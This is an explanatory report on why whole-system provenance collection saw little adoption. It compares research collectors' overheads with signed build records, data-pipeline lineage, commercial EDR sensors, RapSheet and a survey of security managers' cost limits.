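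SherAgent handled roughly 550 alerts a day, so an error rate of 4 percent would mean about 22 wrong investigations a day, and a random check of ten cases would usually miss them all. Li and colleagues also asked ten security practitioners to try the system, and estimate that it saves 10 to 20 minutes per case. They say a whole manual investigation takes just as long, so the estimate seems to leave no time for verifying the answer. A quick check may be enough for a common attack such as hidden cryptocurrency mining, but someone probably still has to examine the graph for a rare, serious one.

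These tools came too late to help PASS or the early versions of CamFlow, but they make poor usability a weaker reason to reject provenance now. Poor usability may never have been decisive for organisations with a pressing need. The company in the SherAgent study was already collecting detailed but incomplete provenance when its investigations depended on manual work and a tool that was wrong about a third of the time. Unlike most of the scientists and administrators at Harvard, it had a reason to put up with the difficulty, because it had hundreds of serious alerts to explain each day.

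## Scientific reproducibility and the narrower records that spread instead

Scientists were among the first to ask for provenance. In *Data Provenance*, Buneman and Tan (2018) trace their interest to biologists on the Human Genome Project, who complained that they were losing track of where their data came from. The biologists kept careful notes of their queries and corrections, but they wanted short answers, such as who had entered a particular number and when, and found these hard to extract from a long chain of updates. PASS and SPADE were also originally intended for scientists.

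### What a scientist could run in 2024

Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, tried to find out which published collectors still worked. They went through 50 results from each of two Google Scholar searches and added a few tools they already knew, for a total of 45. They looked for the source code in the papers and on code-hosting sites, then emailed the authors if they couldn't find it. Several said the code was not available, and some never replied.

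| Outcome | Collectors |
|---|---|
| Worked on every benchmark | 5 |
| Worked on only some benchmarks | 4 |
| The group ran out of time to try it | 5 |
| The group could not reproduce it | 1 |
| No obtainable source code | 11 |
| Needs a custom kernel | 5 |
| Needs particular hardware | 4 |
| Needs programs to be recompiled | 2 |
| Relies on virtual machines that are too slow | 2 |
| Does not run on ordinary Linux | 6 |

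Fifteen collectors met the group's criteria for a test. Nine of them worked, and the group ran out of time for five others, including SPADE. Only OPUS proved impossible to reproduce.

Nine is still a generous count. Four of these tools (strace, ltrace, fsatrace and rr) are general tracing or debugging software, which the group included because so few provenance collectors had public code. CDE, PTU, Sciunit and ltrace failed on some of the benchmarks. The only research collectors that worked on every benchmark were CARE and ReproZip, which record a computation so that someone can repeat it.

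The 11 collectors without source code include PASS and ProTracer, and the five that need a custom kernel include Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow.

### Why tracing slows file-heavy programs

Grayson and colleagues collected benchmarks from earlier papers, added some of their own, and ran the five fully working tools on all of them. They repeated each test three times on a computer with a laptop processor. The table shows how much longer some workloads took with a tool than without one.

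| Workload | fsatrace | CARE | strace | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST genetics search | 0% | 2% | 2% | 93% | 8% |
| Data-science notebook | 4% | 15% | 32% | 20% | 174% |
| Data-science Python scripts | 5% | 85% | 84% | 150% | 346% |
| Compiling with gcc | 4% | 136% | 206% | 321% | 344% |
| Simulated mail server | 2% | 231% | 650% | 259% | 1,733% |
| Web server under load | 5% | 135% | 414% | 1,261% | 724% |
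| Copying files | 37% | 641% | 380% | 232% | 5,791% |
| Average, all workloads | 0% | 45% | 66% | 146% | 193% |

The averages are geometric means, so a few extreme results do not dominate them. With ReproZip, programs took almost three times as long on average, and copying files took 59 times as long. But a biologist who ran only BLAST would barely notice the slowdown from CARE.

All of these tools except fsatrace rely on ptrace, a Linux feature that lets one program watch another. Suppose a traced program asks the kernel to open a file:

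1. The kernel pauses the program and wakes the tracer.
2. The tracer reads the request, including the file's name, and lets the kernel continue.
3. The kernel opens the file and pauses the program again.
4. The tracer reads the result and lets the program carry on.

Each pause requires switching from one program to another and back. If this adds 10 microseconds to every request, a program that makes 100 requests per second takes 0.1 percent longer, and one that makes 50,000 takes 50 percent longer. BLAST spends most of its time computing, so the pauses slow it less than they slow a copying program, which does little except make requests. ReproZip and CARE also save copies of the files a program uses, which adds the most work when the program handles many files.

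Very short programs also slow down, because the computer has to load each one and its libraries from disk. The group ran such programs hundreds or thousands of times in a loop, and some became many times slower.

fsatrace avoids the pauses through library interposition. Most programs open files by calling functions in a standard library, and fsatrace puts its own versions of these functions in front. They log the call inside the program's own process and then pass it on. This is fast, but fsatrace records only what happens to files. For the payroll script, it could show which files the script read and wrote, but not which program had started the script. A program can also avoid this kind of logging by making its requests directly to the kernel. An attacker could exploit that, though a scientist who only wants to repeat an experiment may not mind.

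The review's average for strace is much lower than the 14-fold slowdown in the UnixBench tests with SPADE. The review's programs were more realistic, and Grayson and colleagues set strace to record file opens but not each read and write.

These figures exclude capture inside the kernel, which avoids stopping the program and waking another for every event. The CamFlow group's kernel build took only 2 percent longer with capture on. Houssel and colleagues tested several kinds of eBPF program on the mail-server benchmark and found that capture added about 7 to 9 percent to processor time. They recorded only file creation and did not measure elapsed time, so their result isn't directly comparable with the table's 231 to 1,733 percent for the ptrace tools, but it suggests that the high overheads come largely from ptrace.

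Scientists can easily forget to switch on a provenance collector, but Grayson and colleagues considered most of the tools they tested far too slow to leave on all the time. They thought a faster method might change that, but that someone would still have to deal with storing and querying the records.

Grayson and colleagues also found signs that provenance researchers had turned away from scientific applications. Of 29 publications with benchmarks, 12 tested web servers under load and nine tested browsers, both common concerns in security. Only five used BLAST, the one scientific program to appear in more than one publication. They suggest that many scientists already get provenance from workflow software such as Pegasus. Scientists may choose such software because it makes large computations easier to run in parallel, with provenance as an added benefit.

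### An assessment for a German computing centre

A computing centre could install one collector for everyone, so users wouldn't have to remember to turn it on. In *Provenance Auditing in the GWDG*, Barnstorf (2025), a student, assessed 30 tools for the GWDG, a research computing centre in Göttingen. Barnstorf compared the tools using published papers, without installing or measuring any of them. The comparison shows how a potential adopter might weigh the options, but not what the centre decided.

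The ideal tool would record the input data, the software and its versions, the kernel version and the user. It would also show which part of the input produced which part of the output. It would work with any programming language and inside containers, without any work from users. Barnstorf argued that extra work would reduce adoption because people often understand the benefits of provenance only in hindsight.

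No tool met all these conditions. Barnstorf rejected 21 of the 30 as too specialised or outdated, many because they required workflow software that few people at the GWDG used. Five others worked with common applications. Only the remaining four could in principle cover everything: SPADE, CamFlow, LPS and an older system called ES3.

Barnstorf then ruled out SPADE, CamFlow and ES3 because of their overhead, arguing that even 10 percent was very hard to justify when hardware and electricity cost so much. On a cluster of 1,000 machines, 12 percent overhead is like losing 107 machines, compared with ten at 1 percent.

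CamFlow might have been fast enough for much of the centre's scientific work, although its custom kernel would still have been an obstacle. Barnstorf found no whole-program measurements in the CamFlow paper, only a statement that it performed similarly to earlier systems, and gave its overhead as 12 to 23 percent. The paper does include such measurements, and several are 2 percent or less. The 23 percent listed for PASSv2 was its worst result on local disks, and scientific programs had slowed far less.

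LPS, a collector designed for large scientific computers, came closest to the ideal, with a reported overhead of 1 percent. It keeps overhead that low by recording less detail when a program uses files heavily. Its developers had also never released it.

The other finalists kept much narrower records. ProvBook saves each version of the code and output in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Dataprov works with Snakemake, a popular workflow tool, and lists the files and programs used in a run. Barnstorf acknowledged that people could get much of the same benefit by saving a copy of the Snakemake file each time. PROV-IO, which adds recording to software libraries, was ruled out because administrators would have to keep modifying the libraries as they changed.

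The report concluded that LPS, Dataprov and ProvBook could be worth implementing. LPS was unavailable, so the practical choices were an add-on for notebooks and an add-on for one workflow tool.

Barnstorf then built a new collector for a bachelor's thesis, *Application-agnostic Provenance Auditing for HPC Systems Using libc Interposition* (2026). The collector used the same general technique as fsatrace but also recorded how processes started one another, and it could restore the files from an earlier run. Barnstorf aimed for an overhead below 1 percent.

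The tool worked for programs in C and Python, including two machine-learning tests. It missed many operations in R and almost everything in Go, whose programs often bypass the C standard library. A test in Julia crashed, and so did GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules. It crashed even with a stripped-down version of the tool that intercepted two functions and added a number to a list at each call.

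Barnstorf concluded that library interposition is not safe enough for production on such machines. The crashes are a good reason not to deploy this tool, but they are weaker evidence against library interposition in general, because Barnstorf did not investigate their exact cause.

In the hardest speed test, which made many small reads at random positions, the tool cut reads per second by 69 percent. Most of the delay came from looking up the file's name at every read. Without that lookup, the loss was 12 percent. The test only read and wrote files held in memory, so an ordinary scientific program would lose much less time. Barnstorf recommended eBPF for the next attempt.

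Crashes and overhead clearly mattered in this case. A computing centre can't install software that crashes its users' simulations, and it would need a strong reason to give up a tenth of its capacity. But neither the report nor the thesis describes researchers at the centre asking for provenance. Both start from the principle that scientific results should be reproducible, which most scientists would accept without necessarily being willing to give up computing capacity for it.

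### Signed build records

Companies and open-source projects have meanwhile adopted a much narrower kind of provenance. Most software includes packages, which are reusable pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer who installs a package receives a finished file and usually cannot easily check that it was made from the published source code.

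A build record states where a file came from. The best-known specification is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record includes who or what built the file, the build instructions and settings, and digests of the packages that went into it. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code. *Kettle* (2026) explains that the record is part of a signed statement in a common format called in-toto, which identifies the finished file by its digest. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that GitHub offers similar signed records.

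If the payroll script uses a package for reading spreadsheets, the package's build record can show that GitHub's build service made it from a certain version of its source code. The record contains nothing about salaries.csv, the mail program or anything else that happens on the payroll machine. It also covers only the declared steps of the build, which leaves out most of what the build machine did.

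The demand came from attacks on software suppliers. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* mentions SolarWinds, in which attackers planted malicious code in a company's software updates, and Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common logging package. A signature would not have prevented Log4Shell, since the flaw was in the genuine package, but a list of each program's components helps companies find which of their programs contain the flawed package.

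Stolen accounts are a more direct reason. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript package, to publish two malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains that an attacker with a stolen account can upload a file without using the project's normal build process. The malicious version may then lack the build record that earlier versions had, which can warn users.

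The work of producing these records falls mainly on package maintainers, registries and the companies that run build services. A maintainer has to set up an automated build, and the build service then produces a record for each release. Signing used to require developers to guard a secret key for years. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) credits Sigstore, a signing system, with making signing easier by issuing short-lived keys tied to accounts that people already have. The records add no runtime overhead for people who run the finished software, because the build service makes each record once, before they install anything.

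Even so, most packages have no such record. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of each package in npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found records for between 2.0 and 6.6 percent of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found much higher shares, 43 percent for npm and 40 percent for PyPI, but included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and counted a package if any of those releases had a record. Those samples also included many popular packages. The figures are compatible if active projects have adopted build records and the many small or neglected packages have not.

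Many people who download a package with a build record never check the record. In November 2025, the package installer pnpm added a setting that makes it refuse a new version with weaker evidence than an earlier one, but users have to switch it on. Santos-Grueiro found it switched on in 4,516 public GitHub repositories.

The check also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a single legitimate security fix by hand. It can help only if earlier releases had a record, which was true of 17.5 percent of the packages in Santos-Grueiro's survey of attacks. In reconstructed attacks it flagged 17 malicious releases, but in 15 of those the attacker had enough access to have added the missing evidence. Build records have entered production, but with these limits their benefits are fairly modest, at least against stolen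 accounts.

### Lineage for data pipelines

A data pipeline is a series of automated jobs that copy and transform data, for example from a company's sales database into a monthly report. Data engineers use the word "lineage" for the provenance of data in a pipeline. OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) groups OpenLineage with PROV as a way to describe data, the activities that used the data, and what those activities derived from it.

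An OpenLineage record identifies a job, one run of that job, and the data sets that run read and wrote. If the payroll summary came from a pipeline, the record would link the salary table to the summary table through that month's run. It would probably not include the mail program, which is not part of the pipeline. It would also leave out the libraries, settings and temporary files that fill a whole-system graph.

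The people who want these records are mostly engineers and analysts who have to explain a wrong number. If a table contains errors, they need to know which reports depend on it. Buneman and Tan give the similar example of a sales figure in a company's earnings report. They write that the source data and the program or query that produced the report are likely to be enough to explain the figure, though people sometimes also need the intermediate results.

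Developers of pipeline software do much of the work, since they have to make it send out the records. Apache Airflow, a common pipeline scheduler, has an official OpenLineage add-on. A company that already uses Airflow can turn on the add-on without changing its kernel, but it still has to run a service to collect the records and may have to describe the inputs of unusual jobs by hand.

Adoption of OpenLineage is harder to measure than adoption of build records, because anyone can count the packages in a public registry, while data pipelines run inside companies. OpenLineage has an official add-on, so it is available to ordinary users, which was never true of PASS. The add-on's existence doesn't show how many of them have turned it on.

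Lineage also depends on having a complete list of what a job used. If a script reads a file that nobody declared, the record will be wrong without any sign of an error. Software builds have the same problem. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* cites a test that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. It also cites Rattle, a build tool that traces dependencies so that developers don't have to declare them. Rattle is a small example of tracing for a specific purpose that clearly benefits the person who runs it.

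### Demand and technical cost

These cases don't clearly show whether weak demand or high overhead limited the adoption of whole-system provenance, because build records and pipeline lineage both have less overhead and are more closely tied to a known need. A fair test would require a whole-system collector with as little overhead as a build record, and none of the collectors in the 2024 review came close.

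Build records add no overhead to running software, and the signing tools are easy to use by the standards of this field, yet at least 93 percent of packages in each registry lack a build record. Many of these packages probably have few users and nobody asking for evidence. Adoption is much higher among projects that publish regularly, whose maintainers have more reason to worry about an attack. This difference is consistent with demand having a large effect on adoption.

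Who benefits also affects adoption. A package's users often don't know its maintainers, so a signed record gives them evidence they could not easily get otherwise. Registries and build services can add support once and offer it to everyone. In science, the researcher does the work of recording an experiment, while much of the benefit goes to people who may try to repeat it years later. Those people can rarely insist on a record. A journal or funding agency could require one, but none of the scientific users of PASS or SPADE seems to have adopted either system because of such a requirement.

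Convenience is harder to classify as a matter of demand or burden. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites studies in which developers' decisions to adopt signing depended strongly on how well it fitted their existing work. The same probably applies to scientists. A notebook add-on may produce a poorer record than CamFlow, but a scientist can install it in a minute and see the result in a program she already has open.

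A fuller record would be useful where build records fall short. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild thousands of packages from source and studied 134 cases in which the result did not exactly match the published files. The most common causes were different versions of the build tools, changes the automated build made to the source code, and files it generated along the way. For example, one Python package had been built with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and generated different code.

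A whole-system collector on the original build machine could have recorded which copy of Cython ran and which files it read and wrote. Solarin and colleagues recommend that build services record much less, only the tool versions, the changes to the source code and the steps that affect the result. This would add a few fields to the record that maintainers already publish.

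## Endpoint security products

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is a better test of whether companies will adopt high-overhead capture than build records and pipeline lineage, which hardly affect the machines they describe. An EDR sensor records activity across a whole computer all day, usually with privileged access to the operating system, and companies pay for it. But EDR vendors keep the data volume manageable by leaving out many of the events needed for a provenance graph.

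### What the sensors record

Sysmon is a free Microsoft tool that records much the same activity on Windows as a commercial sensor. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes more than 25 kinds of event, including:

- a process starting, with its command line and the process that started it, and a process ending
- one process opening another or starting a thread inside it, which attackers do to steal passwords or hide their code
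- a program creating, overwriting or deleting a file
- changes to the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings
- lookups of internet addresses, and network connections, which Sysmon leaves out by default because there are so many

Sysmon has no event for an ordinary file read. Microsoft says Sysmon does record programs that bypass the file system and read a disk directly, because attackers use this method to get at protected files. Sysmon is now part of Windows 11, but an administrator still has to enable an optional feature and install the service, according to Windows Forum's *How to Enable and Configure Built-In Sysmon on Windows 11* (2026).

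Commercial sensors leave similar gaps. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) compares the events from Carbon Black, a widely sold EDR product, with a full log of system calls. The table applies that comparison and Microsoft's list of Sysmon events to the payroll example.

| Event | Full system-call log | Carbon Black | Sysmon |
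|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll script starts | yes | yes | yes |
| The script opens and reads salaries.csv | every read | opening only | no |
| The script creates and writes summary.txt | every write | opening only | creation only |
| The mail program opens and reads summary.txt | every read | opening only | no |
| The mail program connects and sends the data | every message | connection only | connection only, if switched on |
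| A program closes a file or connection | yes | no | no |
| A process ends | yes | yes | yes |

The events from SentinelOne and Microsoft Defender appear similar to Carbon Black's. CrowdStrike's Falcon has 58 separate events for writing particular types of file, but apparently none for reading a file or a registry entry.

These choices suit a product that raises alarms. A typical alarm rule checks whether a process touched a certain file, not how often or in what order, so the vendor has little reason to collect thousands of reads. Liu and colleagues write that in practice organisations rely on the sensor's shorter version instead of keeping full system-call logs.

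### What a process tree leaves out

Some EDR products explain an alarm with a process tree, which places each process under the one that started it. With the file and network events that Sysmon can record, the payroll example would look like this:

```
terminal
  └─ payroll script     created summary.txt
desktop
  └─ mail program       connected to 203.0.113.7
```

An analyst who starts from the suspicious connection can trace it to the mail program and then to the desktop, but no further. Neither the script nor the mail program started the other, so they are on separate branches. The data passed between them through summary.txt, but the sensor has no record of the mail program reading that file. With the provenance graph, she could have reached salaries.csv in four steps.

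Attackers can also leave such gaps in the tree. Suppose a malicious program adds a registry entry that makes Windows run it at every login. After the next login, the tree shows the program under a Windows login process. The process that added the entry is on another branch, perhaps from several days earlier, and only the registry entry connects the two. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) described staged attacks that included this technique. They warned that process chains, such as those in Falcon, miss connections through files and the registry, and therefore fail to group alarms from the same attack.

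Carbon Black records each time a program opens a file, so its data can support an approximate provenance graph. But it does not record when the program closes the file. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that data may flow at any time from when the file is opened until the process ends. This assumption includes every real flow but adds false ones. Suppose a payroll script finishes writing summary.txt and then reads holidays.csv to schedule its next run. A full record would show that the script read holidays.csv too late to affect the summary. Without the time at which summary.txt was closed, the script might still have been writing to it, so the summary appears to depend on holidays.csv.

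### Data volumes

Dong and colleagues obtained five days of data from a security company whose EDR product ran on more than 300 servers and office machines. The customers included schools, factories and healthcare providers. The table compares this dataset with a laboratory simulation by the same group, three machines from DARPA's exercises, and the data that Hassan and colleagues collected with Symantec's EDR product. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published totals.

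| Dataset | Machines | Days | Total size | Size per machine per day | Events per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial EDR | 300+ | 5 | 16.85 GB | 11 MB | 11,000 |
| Symantec EDR | 34 | up to 7 | 35 GB | 350 MB | 400,000 |
| Laboratory simulation | 5 | 12 | 23 GB | 380 MB | 830,000 |
| DARPA Theia | 1 | 11 | 7.5 GB | 680 MB | 900,000 |
| DARPA Cadets | 1 | 11 | 14 GB | 1.3 GB | 1.4 million |
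| DARPA Trace | 1 | 11 | 62 GB | 5.6 GB | 6.5 million |

The Trace machine produced about 500 times as much data per day as a machine with the commercial product. Events averaged roughly one kilobyte in both datasets, so the difference comes from the number of events. The commercial sensor kept about one every eight seconds, while Trace recorded 76 per second. At these rates, a company with 1,000 machines would collect 11 GB a day with the commercial product and 5.6 TB a day with Trace.

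Filtering probably explains part of the gap, since a sensor that does not record reads and writes misses most of what a busy program does. Workload may explain another part, because many of the customers' machines were presumably idle at night, whereas the DARPA machine was running a prepared exercise. Nobody ran both collectors on the same machine, so the figures do not show how much each effect contributed.

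The Symantec row is a reason not to treat 11 MB as typical of EDR. Symantec's product recorded about 35 times as many events per machine as the other commercial product. Its 34 machines belonged to a software development team, and compiling software creates many files and processes. Even so, the busiest DARPA machine recorded 16 times as many events as the average machine on that team.

### Alarms as the product

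A company that buys EDR usually already has a security budget and a manager whose job is to prevent break-ins. The vendor tests the sensor on new versions of Windows, fixes it when it fails and writes new rules as attackers change their methods. CamFlow's users, by contrast, had one researcher to contact for help. A vendor can also add features to a sensor that customers already run. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft made Defender's discovery of AI agents on company computers generally available.

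An EDR product also raises alarms without being queried, because it compares events with rules as they arrive. Many of these rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that all ten of the leading products in one industry survey used. A provenance collector stores a history, which is of no use until somebody thinks of a query.

Endpoint security products don't need very accurate alarms. The Symantec product raised 58,096 alarms during the week of the RapSheet experiment, and only 1,104 (1.9 percent) came from the staged attacks. The share of false alarms is probably lower for an ordinary customer, because the researchers had added rules for techniques that are often harmless, such as deleting a file. But in a survey that Hassan and colleagues cite, 35 percent of security teams named the number of alarms as their biggest challenge.

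Buyers also accept short log retention. Hassan and colleagues read the manuals and white papers of the five leading EDR products and found that all of them deleted logs after a few days. Symantec's product set aside 1 GB on each machine by default, enough for two days to a week of logs, so the events that explained an alarm could be deleted over a weekend.

Endpoint products seem to have kept little history because most buyers were paying for alarms and regarded the history as an extra. Hassan and colleagues attribute the short retention to the cost of storage, but 1 GB is a tiny share of a modern disk, and a customer who badly wanted a month of history could have set aside more.

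### RapSheet

Hassan and colleagues built a prototype called RapSheet to add provenance to an existing EDR product. Symantec's sensor supplied the events, and RapSheet used the graph to work out which alarms belonged together:

1. It compares the events with 67 rules based on ATT&CK and marks each match as an alarm.
2. It builds a provenance graph for each machine and marks the alarms on its edges.
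3. It looks for alarms with no earlier alarm in their history. Each of these may be the start of an attack.
4. From each starting point it follows the graph forward and collects all the later alarms that depend on it.
5. It puts the alarms in a group in order of time and gives the group a score.

A single alarm's score is twice its severity plus the likelihood that the technique succeeds, both rated from 1 to 5. The registry entry that runs a program at login is rated 3 for both, so it scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 out of a possible 15.

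RapSheet scores a group of alarms by finding the longest series that follows the usual order of an attack and multiplying the scores of the alarms in it. Suppose a group contains four alarms that score 9 each, for running a program, hiding it, exploring the machine and moving to another machine. If they occur in that order, the group scores 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561. If they occur in reverse order, no two alarms fit the pattern, so the group scores only 9. An attacker can't lower the score by repeating earlier steps, because RapSheet skips alarms that are out of order.

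Symantec's attack specialists staged three kinds of attack on three of the 34 machines, and repeated one of them three times. RapSheet sorted the 58,096 alarms into 681 groups, five of which were real attacks. With the threshold set just low enough to include all five, it eliminated 97.8 percent of the false groups. An analyst would then have about 20 groups to read, 15 of them false. Multiplying all the scores in a group without regard to order ranked the attacks much less accurately.

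This is a large improvement, but there were only five attacks, and the researchers chose the threshold after they knew where those attacks ranked. A real attacker may also skip stages or use a technique that none of the rules covers.

RapSheet also addressed the short history. At regular intervals it deletes from its graph the records of files, connections and finished processes that have no alarm in their past and are not part of one. This removed 63 percent of the edges on average, and up to 87 percent, so a machine could keep an average of 2.7 times as much history in the same space. The remaining graph still connects every alarm to later ones. But if no rule had matched anything in the payroll example, RapSheet would eventually delete the whole path from salaries.csv to the socket, and an analyst who later learned of the leak from a newspaper would have no record of it to search.

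The sensor did not record the messages that Windows components often use to trigger actions in one another. Without these messages the graph fell into disconnected pieces, so Hassan and colleagues had to collect them separately. RapSheet also treated each machine by itself and analysed the logs after the experiment, although Hassan and colleagues thought it could be adapted to run live. It built the graph for most alarms in less than ten seconds.

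Two other companies, Tencent Security and Trend Micro, were already developing P-EDR products when Dong and colleagues interviewed their managers, and VMware described a research project on provenance graphs in *Provenance graphing for EDR NDR XDR*. But as of February 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of only one provenance application, RapSheet, that had been shown to work on EDR data.

### Why the graphs are larger on Windows

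Liu and colleagues tried to trace a longer attack through Carbon Black's data. For three weeks in 2024, four graduate students used sensor-equipped Windows workstations as their main computers, alongside a Linux file server and a Windows login server. A fifth student then broke into all six machines in turn, imitating the criminal group Carbanak.

The part of the graph that showed the attack had 33 nodes on the Linux server and between 3,173 and 24,124 on the Windows machines. On Linux, the kernel usually provides what a program needs from the operating system, and the kernel isn't a node in the graph. Windows gives many such jobs to service programs, which are nodes. One of these services was connected to more than 1,900 processes, and an ordinary search treats all of them as possibly related.

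The group reduced the graphs with four rules. They ignored 80 Windows services that handle each request separately, such as the virus scanner. For services that do pass data on, they linked only events within two seconds of each other. They merged files with similar names and locations, and they removed files and registry entries that only one process had used.

Together these rules reduced the Windows graphs to between 130 and 527 nodes without losing any step of the attack. That is still well above the 50 nodes that security engineers gave as their limit. The last rule also works better for tracing how an attacker moved than for finding out what data the attacker took. For example, only the payroll script uses salaries.csv, so the rule would remove that file from the graph even though an analyst investigating data theft would most need to find it.

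### The CrowdStrike outage and the Windows kernel

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole computer. More than 8 million machines crashed and could not restart normally, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The trade publication Channel Dive calls it the largest IT outage in history and estimates that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion. If the faulty code had been running as an ordinary program, it would probably have crashed without taking down Windows.

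Security vendors had good reasons to run code in the kernel. A kernel driver can inspect a new process and stop it before it runs, and it is harder for malware to disable than an ordinary program. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist quoted in the Channel Dive article, explained that an ordinary program learns of a new process only after it has started, which may be too late if the process is short-lived. Ordinary programs also take longer to get data from the operating system.

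Companies had accepted the kernel drivers of endpoint security products on millions of machines, including some that hospitals depended on, so the danger of kernel code alone is unlikely to explain why they avoided research collectors. They knew who was responsible for Falcon, but if CamFlow or LPM had crashed a server, their own staff would have had to find the fault.

Microsoft responded by building the Windows endpoint security platform, another way for security products to get their data. Windows collects the events and passes them to the security product, which runs as an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial for selected vendors in July 2025. Channel Dive quotes Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the vendors involved, as expecting the work to go on for a long time. The first version became generally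 available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Sophos and Bitdefender planned to release their products before the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, TrendAI and Microsoft planned to release theirs in the first half of 2027. These products may still run partly in the kernel. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, and Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026) describes a partial transition.

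The platform could help provenance research on Windows, because Microsoft would maintain the interface and a collector would need much less porting. But the first release was designed for products that raise alarms. Microsoft lists files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager (which tracks the kernel's internal objects), but not network connections, so a collector might need another source to record the last step of the payroll example.

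### eBPF sensors on Linux

In 2020 Hassan and colleagues described Linux Audit as the standard source of events for most EDR products on Linux. Vendors have since moved towards eBPF. Microsoft's Defender for Linux, for example, now uses it by default in place of Linux Audit. Before an eBPF program runs, the kernel checks that it will finish and that it accesses only permitted memory. A faulty update is therefore much less likely to crash the machine, although errors in the kernel's checks can still let a bad program through.

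The other advantage is speed. Dong and colleagues ran the Redis database on eight machine configurations, from one processor core to 32, and measured how much longer each request took with a collector running. Linux Audit added 158 percent on average, and Sysdig added 16 percent. The result shows how much a company can gain by replacing Linux Audit. It doesn't isolate the effect of eBPF, because Sysdig can collect events through either eBPF or its own kernel module. Neither collector added more than 2 percent on average with OpenSSL, an encryption program that spends most of its time computing.

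An overhead of 16 percent is within the 4 to 22 percent that CamFlow added to Redis in 2017. The test machines and recorded events differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CamFlow was not unusually slow compared with tools that companies use.

An eBPF sensor runs on a company's existing kernel, so it doesn't need the custom kernel that CamFlow required. It could also record every read and write, but the company would have to store far more data, and the vendor's alarm rules would use almost none of the extra data.

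## The 2023 study of what security teams require

The success of endpoint products shows that companies will run a sensor all day, but not how much overhead they would accept for a provenance graph. Dong and colleagues asked the people who make such decisions, interviewing ten managers and sending a questionnaire to a larger group of security engineers. They then checked published papers and working software against the limits the participants gave.

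### The ten managers

Five of the managers worked for organizations that buy security products: ByteDance, Meituan, Peking University, the delivery company S.F. Express and the manufacturer FiberHome. The other five worked for vendors: Tencent Security, Trend Micro, Sangfor, Rising and NSFOCUS. The ten managers had 5 to 21 years of experience, and each interview lasted 30 minutes.

All ten considered P-EDR more effective than ordinary EDR, mainly because the graph links related alarms and shows how an attack began. At ByteDance, analysts start from an alarm, generate a limited graph of what led to it and check the result by hand. This is a narrower goal than capturing a complete history, as PASS and CamFlow were designed to do.

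The paper's tables list four adopters: ByteDance and Meituan as users of P-EDR, and Tencent Security and Trend Micro as developers. Its introduction gives the number as only two, presumably because it leaves out the developers.

All ten managers also complained that EDR and P-EDR products slow down the machines they monitor. Seven complained about false alarms, and seven about gaps in the detection rules.

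### How the managers weighed costs

Eight of the ten managers ranked overhead on the monitored machine as the most important factor in choosing a product. The other two, at ByteDance and Sangfor, ranked the number of alarms first. Only two managers mentioned accuracy, and both ranked it last.

Dong and colleagues explain this with a simple sum that the managers try to minimise:

overall cost = expected loss from attacks + operating cost

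Operating cost includes computing and the analysts' time. A manager can measure both, but she can't observe the losses from attacks that a product would miss, so she tries each product on some test attacks. She treats the expected loss as the same for every product that detects enough of them, and compares those products on operating cost alone.

Suppose two products pass the test, and one adds 5 percent more overhead but would stop a serious break-in every few years. The manager sees the extra overhead every day and has no measurement of the break-in, so she chooses the product with less overhead. In an interview, she would say that overhead is the obstacle. It would be just as true that nobody could show her the benefit of the extra overhead, which is close to the 2019 complaint about the lack of a compelling application.

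Storage mattered much less to the managers than the research literature suggests. Four of the five customers didn't mention it. The fifth, at Peking University, wanted the logs to take up no more than 10 percent of a machine's disk. The five vendors had preferred limits but would accept a product that exceeded them.

Storage was probably a minor concern for the managers because they were used to sensors that discard most events. They might still have rejected the output of a research collector. Their limits ranged from 15 to 100 MB per machine per day. The commercial sensor in the study's data stayed below that range, while the DARPA collectors exceeded it many times over.

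The managers also disagreed with the old complaint that low-level provenance graphs are too hard to read. They said analysts could easily understand a plain graph of processes and files if it was short. The Meituan manager said experienced analysts rarely have trouble and beginners can manage after quick training. The managers at ByteDance and Tencent Security said this training takes 7 to 14 days. The volunteers who struggled in the Harvard viewer study had much less training and much larger graphs.

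The managers' list of factors does not include porting. This omission is weak evidence about research collectors, because EDR vendors handle porting for their customers.

### The limits

Dong and colleagues invited more than 100 security engineers to answer the questionnaire, and 48 completed it. They discarded 11 responses from people who finished in under 100 seconds or answered "I don't know" to more than half the questions. For each factor, the questionnaire divided the managers' range into five equal parts, and the group based the limit for that factor on the part that most of the remaining 37 people chose.

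| Factor | Range in the interviews | Limit from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime overhead | 1–10% | under 3% |
| Memory on the monitored machine | 50–250 MB | under 100 MB |
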